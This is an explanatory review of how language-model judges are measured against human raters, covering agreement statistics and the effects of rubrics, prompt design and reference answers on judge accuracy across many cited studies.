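# How rubrics, reference answers and prompt design change the agreement between language-model judges and human raters

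## What does it mean for a language-model judge to agree with people?

A language-model judge is a large language model that grades, classifies or compares texts in place of a human rater. The texts are usually the outputs of other language models, though judges also mark student exams and classify political documents. The practice spread quickly in 2023, and researchers usually call it "LLM-as-a-judge".

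Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, define it with a short formula:

E ← P(x ⊕ C)

Here x is the item being judged, C is the context around it (mostly the prompt), ⊕ joins the two into one input, P is the language model, and E is the verdict, which may be a score, a label or a choice. The verdict depends on the prompt as well as the answer, so two teams that run the same model over the same answers can get different grades because they wrote different instructions.

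A judge prompt states the task, names the criteria, presents the item and sets the format of the verdict. It may also include a reference answer, which the judge should treat as correct or top-scoring. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) provides an early and influential set of prompts. Its prompt for grading a single answer has the model act as an impartial judge and consider six qualities, including accuracy, depth and creativity. The model then writes a short explanation, followed by a rating from 1 to 10 in double square brackets so that a program can find the number. Another version presents two answers and has the model judge which is better. Many later prompts replace the loose list of qualities with a rubric, a set of written criteria that often describes what each score means.

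Language-model judges are attractive because they cost far less than human raters. Zheng and colleagues paid their raters $20 for every 20 questions, or about $35 an hour. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE cost almost nothing, but they count the words that a text shares with a reference text, and Gu and colleagues note that this works badly for stories or instructions. A language-model judge does not depend on matching words.

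A language-model judge returns a verdict on nearly everything, with a plausible explanation, whether or not the verdict has anything to do with quality. So before researchers let a judge replace raters, they collect human verdicts on a sample of items and measure how closely the judge matches them. These human verdicts, called gold labels, are often averages or majority votes over several raters. The match on this sample is the basis for trusting the judge on all the items that no human will grade, so it matters a good deal how researchers measure it.

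### Measuring agreement on labels

The obvious measure is percentage agreement, the share of items that the judge and the humans label the same way. Suppose humans grade 200 answers and pass 160 of them, and two judges then grade the same answers.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Humans pass, judge passes | 160 | 140 |
| Humans pass, judge fails | 0 | 20 |
| Humans fail, judge passes | 40 | 20 |
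| Humans fail, judge fails | 0 | 20 |
| Percentage agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.375 |

When one label is common, a judge can often match the human raters without telling good answers from bad, and percentage agreement does not correct for this. Judge A passes every answer, yet it agrees with the humans exactly as often as Judge B, which catches half of the bad answers.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

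κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement. Pe is the agreement two raters would reach by chance if each assigned labels at their usual rates without looking at the items. For Judge A, Pe is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, the same as Po, so kappa is 0. Judge B passes 80% of answers, as the humans do, so Pe is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 and kappa is 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative kappa means less agreement than chance would give. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, cites a real dataset where 80% agreement went with a higher kappa, 0.59.

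Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly all items carry one label. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three human experts agreed with one another on 92.6% of annotations, but their kappa was 0.067. Almost every label was "correct", which made the expected chance agreement so high that a few disagreements brought kappa close to zero. The paper therefore adds an adjusted kappa of 0.853. With two labels, though, that adjustment only doubles the proportion of agreement and subtracts one, so it would give Judge A and Judge B the same 0.6 and fail to expose a judge that passes everything. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) takes the more cautious approach of reporting raw agreement alongside the chance-corrected figures, which seems better.

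*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) objects to kappa for a different reason. Kappa treats the gold labels as one more rater with its own pass rate. Someone who takes the gold labels as the truth could instead average the percentage of human-passed answers that the judge also passes and the percentage of human-failed answers that it also fails. By this measure, Judge A scores 50% and Judge B about 69%. The two percentages are also useful separately because they show whether a judge errs by passing bad answers or by failing good ones, which neither kappa nor percentage agreement shows.

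Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters and allows for missing labels. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, define it as one minus the ratio of the disagreement observed within texts to the disagreement expected from the overall mix of labels. Alpha calculates the expected disagreement from everyone's pooled labels. For Judge A and the humans, 90% of the pooled labels are passes, so two labels drawn at random would differ about 18% of the time. The observed disagreement is 20%, so alpha is slightly negative, at −0.11. For Judge B it is 0.38. Alpha shares kappa's weakness with lopsided labels, and a single alpha for a whole group does not show which rater disagrees with the rest.

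### Measuring agreement on scores

When a judge gives scores, it can be nearly right, but plain kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as the same disagreement as a 1 against a 5. Weighted versions of kappa and alpha penalise larger disagreements more, but many studies of scoring judges report a correlation instead. Spearman's rank correlation measures how similarly two raters order the items, and Pearson's measures how closely their scores follow a straight line. Neither changes if one rater scores every item lower by the same amount.

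If humans score four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a judge scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5, both correlations are 1, even though the judge scores every answer one point higher than the humans do.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) splits the variation in scores into a part that comes from real differences between answers and a part that comes from the raters. It exists in several versions, and the choice among them matters here. For a single rater and absolute agreement, *Metric Match* (2026) gives the formula

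ICC(2,1) = (R − E) / (R + (k − 1)E + (k/n)(C − E))

where n is the number of items, k the number of raters, and R, C and E are the mean squares (average squared variation) between items, between raters and left over. The term with C carries the difference in severity. In the four-answer example R is 3.33, C is 2 and E is 0, so the ICC is 0.77. The version known as ICC(3,1) drops the last term and measures consistency only. It comes out at 1, like the correlations.

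The right version of the ICC depends on the use. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) uses ICC(3,1) to compare models with human examiners, on the grounds that a grader who is always 0.3 points too strict can be corrected by adding 0.3, while a wrong ordering is hard to fix. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses the absolute version because in that study the scores themselves have to match. Even the absolute version measures error relative to how much the answers differ, so the same misses in points give a lower ICC on a batch of similar answers than on a varied one. *BenGER* (2026), which tests models on German legal reasoning, adds the average miss in grade points and a kappa at the pass mark, because a judge can order essays well and still fail the wrong students.

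### The human ceiling

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with each other on the same items, a level known as the human ceiling. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for undesirable behaviour in AI systems, a judge agreed with human annotators on 86.7% of labels, with a kappa of 0.71. Pairs of annotators agreed on 88.9%, with a kappa of 0.76. The judge therefore agreed with annotators almost as well as they agreed with each other, even though a kappa of 0.71 looks middling on its own.

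In 2023, Zheng and colleagues published the comparison that first gave language-model judges credibility. They had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare six chatbots' answers to the 80 questions of MT-Bench, and had GPT-4 compare the same pairs. On the first turn of each question, GPT-4 matched a human's vote 66% of the time, and two humans matched each other 63% of the time. With ties excluded, the figures were 85% and 81%. The often-repeated claim that GPT-4 agrees with humans "over 80%" of the time, about as often as humans agree with each other, rests on this second pair, which leaves out about a third of the votes.

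A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, partly because of how agreement is counted. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of people agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. Zheng and colleagues noticed this and also compared both GPT-4 and individual people with the majority vote. GPT-4 matched the majority less often than individual people did, at 67% against 81% with ties included and 85% against 90% without them. The human figures are somewhat too high, because each person's own vote counts toward the majority.

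*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) has the cleanest method for comparing a judge with human raters. It holds out one rater, averages the others, and scores both the judge and the held-out rater against that average. Both need the same target because an average of several raters is less noisy than any one of them, which makes it easier to correlate with. The paper tested five judges, including GPT-4 and Grok 4, on answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. On task quality, a criterion with checkable answers, the judges correlated at 0.418 with single raters and at 0.519 with the mean of three raters. Human raters correlated with each other at 0.474, so using the 0.519 figure would have made the judges seem to agree with people better than people agree with each other, when the like-for-like figure of 0.418 shows they agreed less well.

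With single raters on both sides, the judges reached 88% of the human level on task quality. They did worse on two criteria that are more subjective, reaching 58% on whether the language sounded acceptable and 66% on whether the answer contained made-up content. Yet on those two criteria the judges agreed with one another about as well as the humans did, so agreement within a panel of judges is no substitute for gold labels.

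Nakamura and colleagues report better results with newer models. They took yes-or-no classification tasks from 14 political science studies, drew 100 texts from each, and gave the same written instructions to three human coders and 13 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apart from one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the humans about as well as the humans agreed with each other. Model agreement also fell where human agreement fell. Disagreements were concentrated on the same texts, which suggests that the texts or instructions were ambiguous, not that either side was simply making mistakes. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the three coders here were the authors themselves, and a yes-or-no question with written rules is easier to agree on than the acceptability of a sentence in Odia.

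Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a human label should not automatically take precedence when a judge disagrees with it. Earlier work by Zheng and colleagues supports this. When raters saw a GPT-4 verdict that contradicted their own, they called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some of that may be deference to a well-written explanation. Still, agreement with gold labels measures how well a judge reproduces a particular set of human verdicts, and measures correctness only as far as those verdicts are correct. An overall figure can also mix clear items with contested ones, and *Beyond correlation* (2024) showed that a single correlation may then hide where the machine labels go wrong.

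### When a high correlation conceals weaker agreement

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 judges on 1,994 answers to factual questions. The judges compared each answer with a reference answer and graded it as wrong, partly right or right. Three trained annotators did the same, and the average kappa between them was 0.801. A model counted as a top judge if its scores correlated with the average human score at 0.80 or more and its kappa with the humans was no more than one standard deviation below the humans' kappa with each other.

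Thirty-six judges passed the correlation test, but nine of them then failed the kappa test. Those nine included GPT-4o, with a correlation of 0.818 and a kappa of 0.728, and the chat version of GPT-5, with a correlation of 0.809 and a kappa of 0.720.

The finding is sound but milder than it is sometimes presented. All nine had kappas between 0.71 and 0.75, which is still substantial by the usual conventions. The difference between passing and failing is also small. One model passed with 0.753 while another failed with 0.754, because Han and colleagues recalculate the human baseline for each judge. Two small models lower in their results provide better evidence. Nemotron-Mini-4B and Qwen2.5-7B had the same correlation of 0.67, but their kappas were 0.615 and 0.532, a difference that correlation alone would have missed. Han and colleagues also describe a judge that scores everything 0.3 points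 too low and has a correlation of 0.95 and a kappa of 0.45, but that is an illustration and not one of the 54.

### Agreement depends on the task

A judge that passes such a test on factual questions may not pass it on other tasks. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) assembled JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with human verdicts on qualities ranging from grammar to translation quality, and ran 11 models of that year on it. GPT-4o did best overall, with an average kappa of 0.28 on tasks with labels and an average rank correlation of 0.50 on tasks with graded scores. Its kappa ranged from −0.24 for judging whether a chatbot's reply is safe to 0.84 for picking the answer that follows an instruction.

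Some of this spread reflects the human ceiling. On the safety task, a single human matched the pooled human verdict with a kappa of only 0.27, so no judge could have done well. But the low ceiling does not explain a negative score, which arose because the models tended to answer "unsafe" or "unsure" where people answered "safe". Nor does the ceiling explain every difference between tasks. GPT-4o reached 0.72 against a ceiling of 0.74 when judging whether a summary is faithful to its article, but only 0.42 against a ceiling of 1.0 when judging whether a chain of logical reasoning is sound. On graded tasks, all 11 models also agreed better with non-expert raters than with experts, which weakens the case for using them to replace experts.

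These models are at least two generations old, and the averages should be higher today, but agreement is still uneven. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three judges with a human consensus on chatbot replies to users who show signs of psychosis. Kappa was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi, and it ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 across the seven criteria. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* found that agreement with experts ranged from 66% to 96% across 13 medical studies. Bavaresco and colleagues advise checking a judge against human labels for each task before using it, and that advice still applies.

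### Changing one part of the prompt

Figures like these cannot show how to write a judge prompt, because the studies differ in their models, items, raters and statistics as well as their prompts. Any of these differences could explain why one study reports 0.8 and another 0.3. To find out what a reference answer or a rubric contributes, a researcher has to run the same judge twice on the same gold-labelled items, changing only that part of the prompt. The gold labels and the human ceiling then stay fixed, and the difference in agreement between the two runs measures the effect of the change.

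That difference needs a margin of error, which should be calculated by comparing the two prompts item by item, since both were tested on the same items. Suppose that on 200 answers the old prompt matches the humans 160 times and the new one 170 times, a gain of five percentage points. If the new prompt gained ten matches and lost none, the 95% interval for the gain runs from about 2 to 8 points. If it gained 30 and lost 20, the interval runs from about −2 to 12 points, so the new prompt may be no better than the old one. Readers cannot distinguish these cases if a study reports only that agreement rose from 80% to 85%.

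For kappa or a correlation, which has no such simple calculation, researchers use a paired bootstrap. They randomly draw a new sample from the original items, with repeats allowed, and compute the difference in agreement between the two prompts on that sample. They repeat this perhaps a thousand times, and the middle 95% of the differences gives the interval. Mukherjee and colleagues did this with 405 items and 1,000 draws when they compared versions of their judges. The interval accounts for chance in which items were in the set, which matters considerably when the set is small. It does not account for changes in the judge's answers when the identical prompt is run again, so careful researchers repeat the runs too.

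Changing one part of a prompt can also have unintended effects. For instance, a new output format may produce more replies that a program cannot read, and how those replies are handled then affects the score. In JUDGE-BENCH, Bavaresco and colleagues replaced each unusable reply with a random verdict, which lowers agreement for reasons unrelated to judgement.

The choice of outcome also matters, because a prompt can make a judge more consistent without making it agree more with people. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues added three worked examples to GPT-4's prompt and checked how often it gave the same verdict when they swapped the order of the two answers. That rate rose from 65.0% to 77.5%, but agreement with the human raters stayed about the same.

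## Does a reference answer bring the judge closer to human labels?

A judge that sees only a question and an answer has to work out the correct answer itself. If the prompt includes a reference answer, the judge only has to check whether the given answer agrees with it. That is usually much easier, so a reference should help most on problems the judge could not have solved alone.

One question in a finance benchmark is about how a telephone lease affects a company's accounts for 2023. The company leases the telephones for two years from April 2023, paying $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each year. Without a reference answer, the judge has to apply the simple treatment that the international lease standard allows for low-value items. It then has to spread the $21,000 evenly over two years, take nine months' worth and subtract the payment already made. With the reference answer,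 the judge checks for an expense of $7,875 and an accrual of $4,875.

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, graded answers to such questions with two versions of one prompt.

| | Without a reference | With a reference |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Impartial judge of correctness | The same |
| Material | Question and answer | Question, reference and answer |
| Status of the reference | – | "The reference answer is always correct" |
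| First step | Identify any mistakes | Compare the answer with the reference, then identify any mistakes |
| Verdict | An explanation, then "correct" or "incorrect" in double square brackets | The same |

The second version adds both the reference and an instruction to compare, so the reference is not quite the only difference between the two. Krumdick and colleagues also ran a cleaner test by swapping one reference for another within the second version.

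### An early test on mathematics

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare two weak chatbots' answers to ten mathematics questions. They showed each pair in both orders, which gave 20 verdicts, and counted a failure whenever GPT-4 marked an incorrect answer as correct. GPT-4 failed 14 times with the default prompt, 6 times when told to reason step by step, and 3 times when given a reference answer.

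With only ten questions, the drop from 14 failures to 3 is probably still too large to be chance, but the difference between 6 and 3 could easily be. GPT-4 sometimes failed on elementary problems that it solved correctly when asked separately, because the wrong answers in the prompt misled it. A reference can therefore help even a judge that is able to solve the problem, by giving it a correct answer to compare with a plausible mistake.

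### Questions the judge cannot answer itself

Krumdick and colleagues tested the idea on 200 questions. Financial professionals wrote 160 of them, with reference answers, spending about an hour on each. The other 40 were the mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, which came with reference answers written by GPT-4. Fifteen of those answers were wrong or used invalid reasoning, and the researchers corrected them before the test.

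Six models then answered all 200 questions, and three people graded each of the 1,200 answers as correct, incorrect or unsure. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers on which the graders reached no consensus or mostly chose "unsure". Five of the six models also served as judges, and each judge's verdict was the majority of five runs. The models all date from around 2024, so the exact levels of agreement are out of date.

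The judges had also answered the questions themselves, so the researchers could separate the questions a judge got right from those it got wrong. The table gives Cohen's kappa between the judge and the human graders when the judge marks one answer at a time.

| Judge | Questions it got wrong: no reference | Its own answer as reference | Expert reference | Questions it got right: no reference | Its own answer as reference | Expert reference |
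|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Phi-4 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 |

On questions that a judge had itself answered incorrectly, its verdicts without a reference agreed with human labels barely more often than chance. An expert reference answer raised agreement to at least 0.56 for every judge. The reference also helped on questions the judge had answered correctly, but by much less.

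With the expert reference, GPT-4o's agreement with the graders, measured by kappa, was higher on the questions it had failed than on the others. The mix of right and wrong answers differs between the two groups of questions, and kappa is sensitive to that mix. On F1, another measure of agreement, GPT-4o scores 0.84 on the questions it failed and 0.86 on the others. Without a reference, the F1 scores are 0.34 and 0.83, so the sharp drop in agreement on the questions it failed is not just a result of how kappa is calculated.

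Across all questions, GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.47 without a reference and 0.68 with an expert's reference. Qwen 2.5 7B, a far smaller model, reached 0.63 with the expert's reference, which is higher than GPT-4o without one. The researchers also wrote a second set of prompts from scratch, and the expert's reference again produced the highest agreement for every judge.

### Whose reference answer?

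The cheapest reference is one the judge writes itself, but it helps little on questions the judge gets wrong, because the judge then compares every answer with its own mistake. When GPT-4o had to choose the correct answer from a pair, its own reference raised kappa from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it had got right and lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 on those it had got wrong. An expert reference gave 0.92 and 0.83, respectively. Nobody knows in advance which questions the judge will get wrong, so it is hard to use its own references only where they help.

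A judge that writes its own reference answer also still favours its own work. In Krumdick and colleagues' study, judges on average marked more wrong answers as correct when they had written those answers themselves. This gap was especially large when judges had no reference or used one they had written, and it was smaller when they used an expert's reference.

Another model's answer works well as a reference if somebody has checked it. On the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the researchers gave all five judges its verified answer as the reference. Average kappa was 0.61, compared with 0.69 with the expert's answer and 0.46 with no reference. The margins of error for 0.61 and 0.69 overlap. A reference edited to contain a mistake gave only 0.21, so correctness evidently matters more than who wrote the text. Checking a model's draft takes less work than writing an answer from scratch,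 and a team can use the same reference to grade every model's answer to that question.

The size of the expert's advantage deserves some caution because the human graders used the same reference. They were told to grade only against it and to treat it as correct even if they spotted an error. One published question requires calculating the ratio of a class of securities to the value of the underlying property. The expert first subtracts a sum that the sponsor retains and gets 34.53%. A judge that divides by the full appraised value gets about 33.3%. A grader following the instructions had to fail 33.3%, whichever convention is better, and a judge without the reference had no way to determine that.

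So part of the gain comes from telling the judge which answer the graders were given. That cannot explain the whole pattern, because the graders used references for every question, yet judges without references did far better on questions they could answer themselves. The experiment also measures agreement only with people who had a reference. People grading from their own knowledge might have disagreed with the judge, and with each other, on different answers.

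### Does a reference still matter for current judges?

A judge from late 2026 can answer many questions that GPT-4o could not. If the account above is right, references should matter less on those questions and just as much on questions the newer judge still cannot answer. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, chose questions that judges still cannot answer. They asked for statistics about perovskite solar cells, such as the median efficiency of a group of devices, drawn from 45,441 experimental records. No model could reliably recall such figures.

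Six question-answering systems, all built on the model Qwen3-14B, produced 4,530 answers to 755 questions. About a fifth of the answers were right. Three judges graded every answer under three conditions. A program, rather than people, assigned the gold labels, so the kappas below directly measure how well the judges told right answers from wrong ones.

| Judge | Question and answer only | With retrieved passages and query logs | With the reference answer |
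|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.557 | 0.576 | 0.982 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.087 | 0.226 | 0.673 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.112 | 0.248 | 0.621 |

The pattern from 2024 holds with a current frontier model, and a small judge with the reference again agrees with human labels more than a large one without it. On questions that compare materials or ask about trends over time, Opus did little better than chance without the reference, with kappas of 0.09 or less, but reached 0.90 and 0.92 with it.

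The figure of 0.982 is probably close to the best case for any judge, because Opus received the tolerance rule along with the reference (for example, that a value within 1% counts as correct), and the program had used the same rules to set the gold labels. Human graders rarely apply such exact rules. Qwen3-8B, a smaller judge, still passed 17% of the wrong answers when given the reference, so even this kind of comparison takes some ability.

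Retrieved passages were a poor substitute for a reference here because eight passages are too few to determine a median over hundreds of papers. Passages do help when they contain the answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested a judge on 500 pairs from a question-answering dataset in which each question has one correct answer. Balanced accuracy was 0.645 with neither a passage nor a reference, 0.852 with a background passage and 0.919 with the reference instead. Some of the reference's advantage was mechanical, because the correct answers in that dataset repeat the reference. On news summaries, by contrast, a judge given only a reference summary did no better than one given no supporting material.

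References can also make cheap judges about as accurate as expensive ones. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested 14 "decision models", which are meant as quick replacements for ordinary judges. The test used JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is right and the other wrong. With a reference, eleven of the models scored between 90.3% and 93.4%, which was statistically indistinguishable from Claude Opus's score. One small model, Kev-4B, came close to Opus on three of the benchmark's four parts but scored 79% against Opus's 98% on code, perhaps because two correct programs can look nothing alike.

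### Leniency without a reference

Without a reference answer, judges tend to pass wrong answers more often than they fail correct ones. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, studied this tendency in three languages and in two stages. The calibration stage assessed the judge's knowledge of the task it would grade. The sensitivity stage varied whether the prompt contained a reference answer and where it appeared.

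Without a reference answer, the judges over-credited incorrect answers. Adding one reversed as many as 85% of the correct-or-incorrect verdicts in some settings. On a subset of answers that people had also graded, the changes generally moved the judges towards the human labels. This comparison matters more than the number of reversals, because a reversed verdict is not necessarily a better one.

Varying the reference's position is sensible because other studies usually fix it. Krumdick and colleagues always put the reference before the answer under review, so their results may not carry over exactly to other layouts. Kranti and Vajjala advise anyone who plans to use a judge without references to write references for a sample first and see how much the verdicts change. This takes little work and shows whether the judge is lenient before it grades thousands of items.

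Leniency also affects numerical scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judges rate single answers to 5,000 prompts without reference answers. The scores clustered near the top of the scale, which the paper attributes to most answers looking strong when judged alone.

In the solar-cell study, judges were more lenient with some systems than with others, which can distort rankings as well as inflate scores. One of the six systems answered purely from memory and was right 4.2% of the time, yet both Qwen judges ranked it first when they had no references. Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3% of the system's wrong answers, presumably because they were fluent and nothing in the prompt contradicted them.

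Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently. Without a reference answer or query results, it was not lenient overall, accepting 11.1% of wrong answers and rejecting 30.7% of correct ones. But it accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers from one system, which answered by querying the database, and put that system's accuracy at 66.4% when the true figure was 52.6%. Showing Opus the queries and their results cut the rate of accepted wrong answers to 26.0%, and showing it the reference answer cut the rate to 0.8%.

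With passages and query logs in the prompt, Opus's grades gave an overall accuracy of 20.8%, close to the true 20.4%. But Opus failed a third of the correct answers and passed enough wrong ones to offset those errors, so a team that checked only the average would have concluded that the judge worked.

### What a judge still gets wrong with a reference

*Reference-Guided Verdict* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2024) shows how agreement varies when every judge has a reference. The prompt contained the question, the answer and the reference, and asked for "true" or "false" with a short explanation. Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B judged answers to 100 questions from each of three datasets, and three graduate students did the same. The study did not test judges without a reference, so it cannot measure how much the reference changed agreement.

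Agreement with the students' majority was high on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, whose answers are mostly names and short facts. The best kappa on TriviaQA was 0.93. Agreement was lower on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, where kappa on Llama's answers was 0.78 for Mistral and 0.74 for Llama. Good answers to these questions can take many forms, and the judges were stricter than the students about what counted as a match. By majority vote, the judges passed 48% of Llama's answers and the students passed 55%.

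All three students gave the same verdict on 82% to 86% of TruthfulQA answers, compared with 93% to 99% on the other two sets, so their own disagreement explains some of the shortfall. Taking the majority verdict of the three judges improved agreement in most cases. Still, a reference evidently helps a judge less when a correct answer does not have to resemble it.

### Tasks without one right answer

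For a request such as "summarise this article for a child", a reference is only one example of a good response. A judge that treats it as the only correct answer will mark down good responses that differ from it, so the prompt has to explain how to use the reference. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote such a prompt, called RefEval.

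In RefEval, the judge chooses which of two outputs follows an instruction better, using a reference that the prompt presents as an effective and factually correct response. The judge should check facts against the reference, work out what makes it helpful and natural, and consider how closely each output matches it. The prompt also discourages content that goes beyond the reference. The judge returns its choice without an explanation.

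Shi and colleagues tested the RefEval prompt with 11 open-weight judges, mostly from 2024, on five datasets of human preferences. GPT-4o wrote the references. Averaged over both orders of presentation, the judges chose the output that people preferred in 79.1% of pairs with RefEval and 72.3% with a standard prompt without a reference.

That gain of 6.8 points combines the effects of adding a reference and improving the standard prompt's instructions. The researchers also wrote a prompt without a reference that, like RefEval, told the judge to consider factual accuracy and wordiness. It scored 73.7%. Compared with that prompt, the reference and the guidance on using it add 5.4 points. Separating the two effects matters even more for individual judges.

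| Judge | Standard prompt, no reference | Improved prompt, no reference | RefEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 47.0% | 61.2% | 69.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.1% | 72.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.0% | 71.8% | 79.4% |
| Mistral Nemo | 65.6% | 63.7% | 73.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 81.5% | 83.3% | 82.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 79.4% | 83.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.2% | 85.6% | 85.9% |

Shi and colleagues highlight Llama 3 8B's gain of 17.4 points, but about 12 of those points came from the improved prompt, without any reference. The reference helped weak judges most, adding roughly 5 to 10 points for the four smaller models at the top of the table. The two largest judges gained about a point or less, and Qwen 2.5 14B did slightly worse with it.

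Adding a reference to an existing prompt raised agreement with human labels only slightly, from 72.3% to 74.0% for one standard prompt and from 72.5% to 74.8% for another. The benefit also depended on the dataset. On a set of deliberately misleading pairs, RefEval scored 74.9%, compared with 67.8% for the improved prompt without a reference. On MT-Bench, the most conversational of the five datasets, RefEval scored 76.7% and the best prompt without a reference scored 76.5%.

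RefEval also increased how often two judges chose the same output, from 76.6% to 81.4%. This is reassuring only because agreement with human raters rose too.

Strong judges gained more from references that people had corrected than from references they had written themselves. GPT-4o scored 87.6% with its own references, compared with 86.8% with the improved prompt and no reference. People then corrected some of the references for the misleading pairs. On these pairs, GPT-4o scored 85.4% with no reference, 86.8% with its own and 88.4% with the corrected ones, and GPT-4.1 gained by similar amounts. The corrections added between one and two points, which may not justify the labour unless the judge has a great deal of grading to do.

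Telling a strong judge to rely heavily on the reference can lower its agreement with human labels. Another of Shi and colleagues' prompts, RefMatch, told the judge to pick whichever output was more similar to the reference. The 11 weaker judges reached 77.7% with it, well above their scores without a reference. GPT-4o fell to 84.6%, about two points below its score without one. Similarity to a good example helps a judge that cannot assess quality reliably, but GPT-4o could already judge better without relying on similarity.

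*To Jev or Not to Jev* reports less favourable results for references on open tasks, partly because it compares them with a stronger alternative, a checklist of requirements. On the benchmark RewardBench 2, where many items have no single checkable answer, eleven of the 14 decision models were less accurate with a reference than with a checklist. On the part that tests precise instruction-following, Kev-4B scored 28% with a reference and 50% with a checklist.

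## When does a reference answer mislead the judge?

A reference answer raises agreement with human labels only if the judge follows it, it is correct, and a good answer has to match it. Researchers have studied what happens when each condition fails.

### When the reference contradicts what the judge knows

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave judges short factual questions from four datasets, but replaced each correct reference answer with a wrong one. In a random swap, the replacement was another answer of the same type from the same dataset, such as 126 instead of 10 for the number of University of California campuses. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 supplied a believable mistake, such as saying Iceland is made up of glaciers instead of volcanoes. The researchers kept only replacements that conflicted with the judges' own knowledge.

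Each question also had two sentence-long answers, one stating the correct answer and one stating the replacement. The judge had to grade them against whichever reference was in the prompt, so each answer should pass only with the matching reference. Guessing would score 50%. With a swapped reference, a judge that relied on its own knowledge would score close to zero because it would get both answers wrong.

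The table shows results for random swaps on SciQ, a set of science questions. The last two columns split the swapped-reference score into its two parts.

| Judge | Accuracy, correct reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Passes the answer that matches the swapped reference | Fails the true answer, which does not match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 32.1% | 81.2% |
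| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30.3% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 99.1% | 54.7% | 18.3% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning version | 98.3% | 58.3% | 92.7% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 91.8% |

Eleven of the 13 judges lost 40 points or more in this test. Most of them rejected an answer that repeated the reference. The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B usually accepted the matching answer but also wrongly passed the true one, which the reference contradicted.

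GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any dataset with either kind of swap, which doesn't fit Lee and colleagues' conclusion that judges in general are vulnerable. The larger reasoning version of Qwen3, with 30 billion parameters, lost 13.8 points on SciQ and less on the other datasets. Size alone did not help, since some larger models did worse than smaller ones from the same family. Frontier judges released since GPT-5 probably behave more like it than like GPT-4o, but anyone using a small open model as a cheap judge should still expect the problem.

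The losses were smaller with plausible swaps. GPT-4o, for example, fell from 99.1% to 77.1% on SciQ. The losses were also smaller on questions whose answers change quickly. This is reassuring, because that is where a judge's knowledge is most likely to be out of date and the reference is most likely to be right.

In another test, the researchers took questions on which the judge's own answer differed from the dataset's and used the judge's answer as the replacement reference. Grading accuracy was then almost the same with either reference. Lee and colleagues infer that judges can compare an answer with a reference and fail only when the reference conflicts with their knowledge. But the original references in this test also contradicted the judge's answers, and the judges graded about as accurately against those. So a conflict alone is apparently not enough to make a judge fail, and the judge's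 knowledge probably has to be firm as well. This would explain why, in Krumdick and colleagues' study, expert references helped so much on questions the judges had got wrong.

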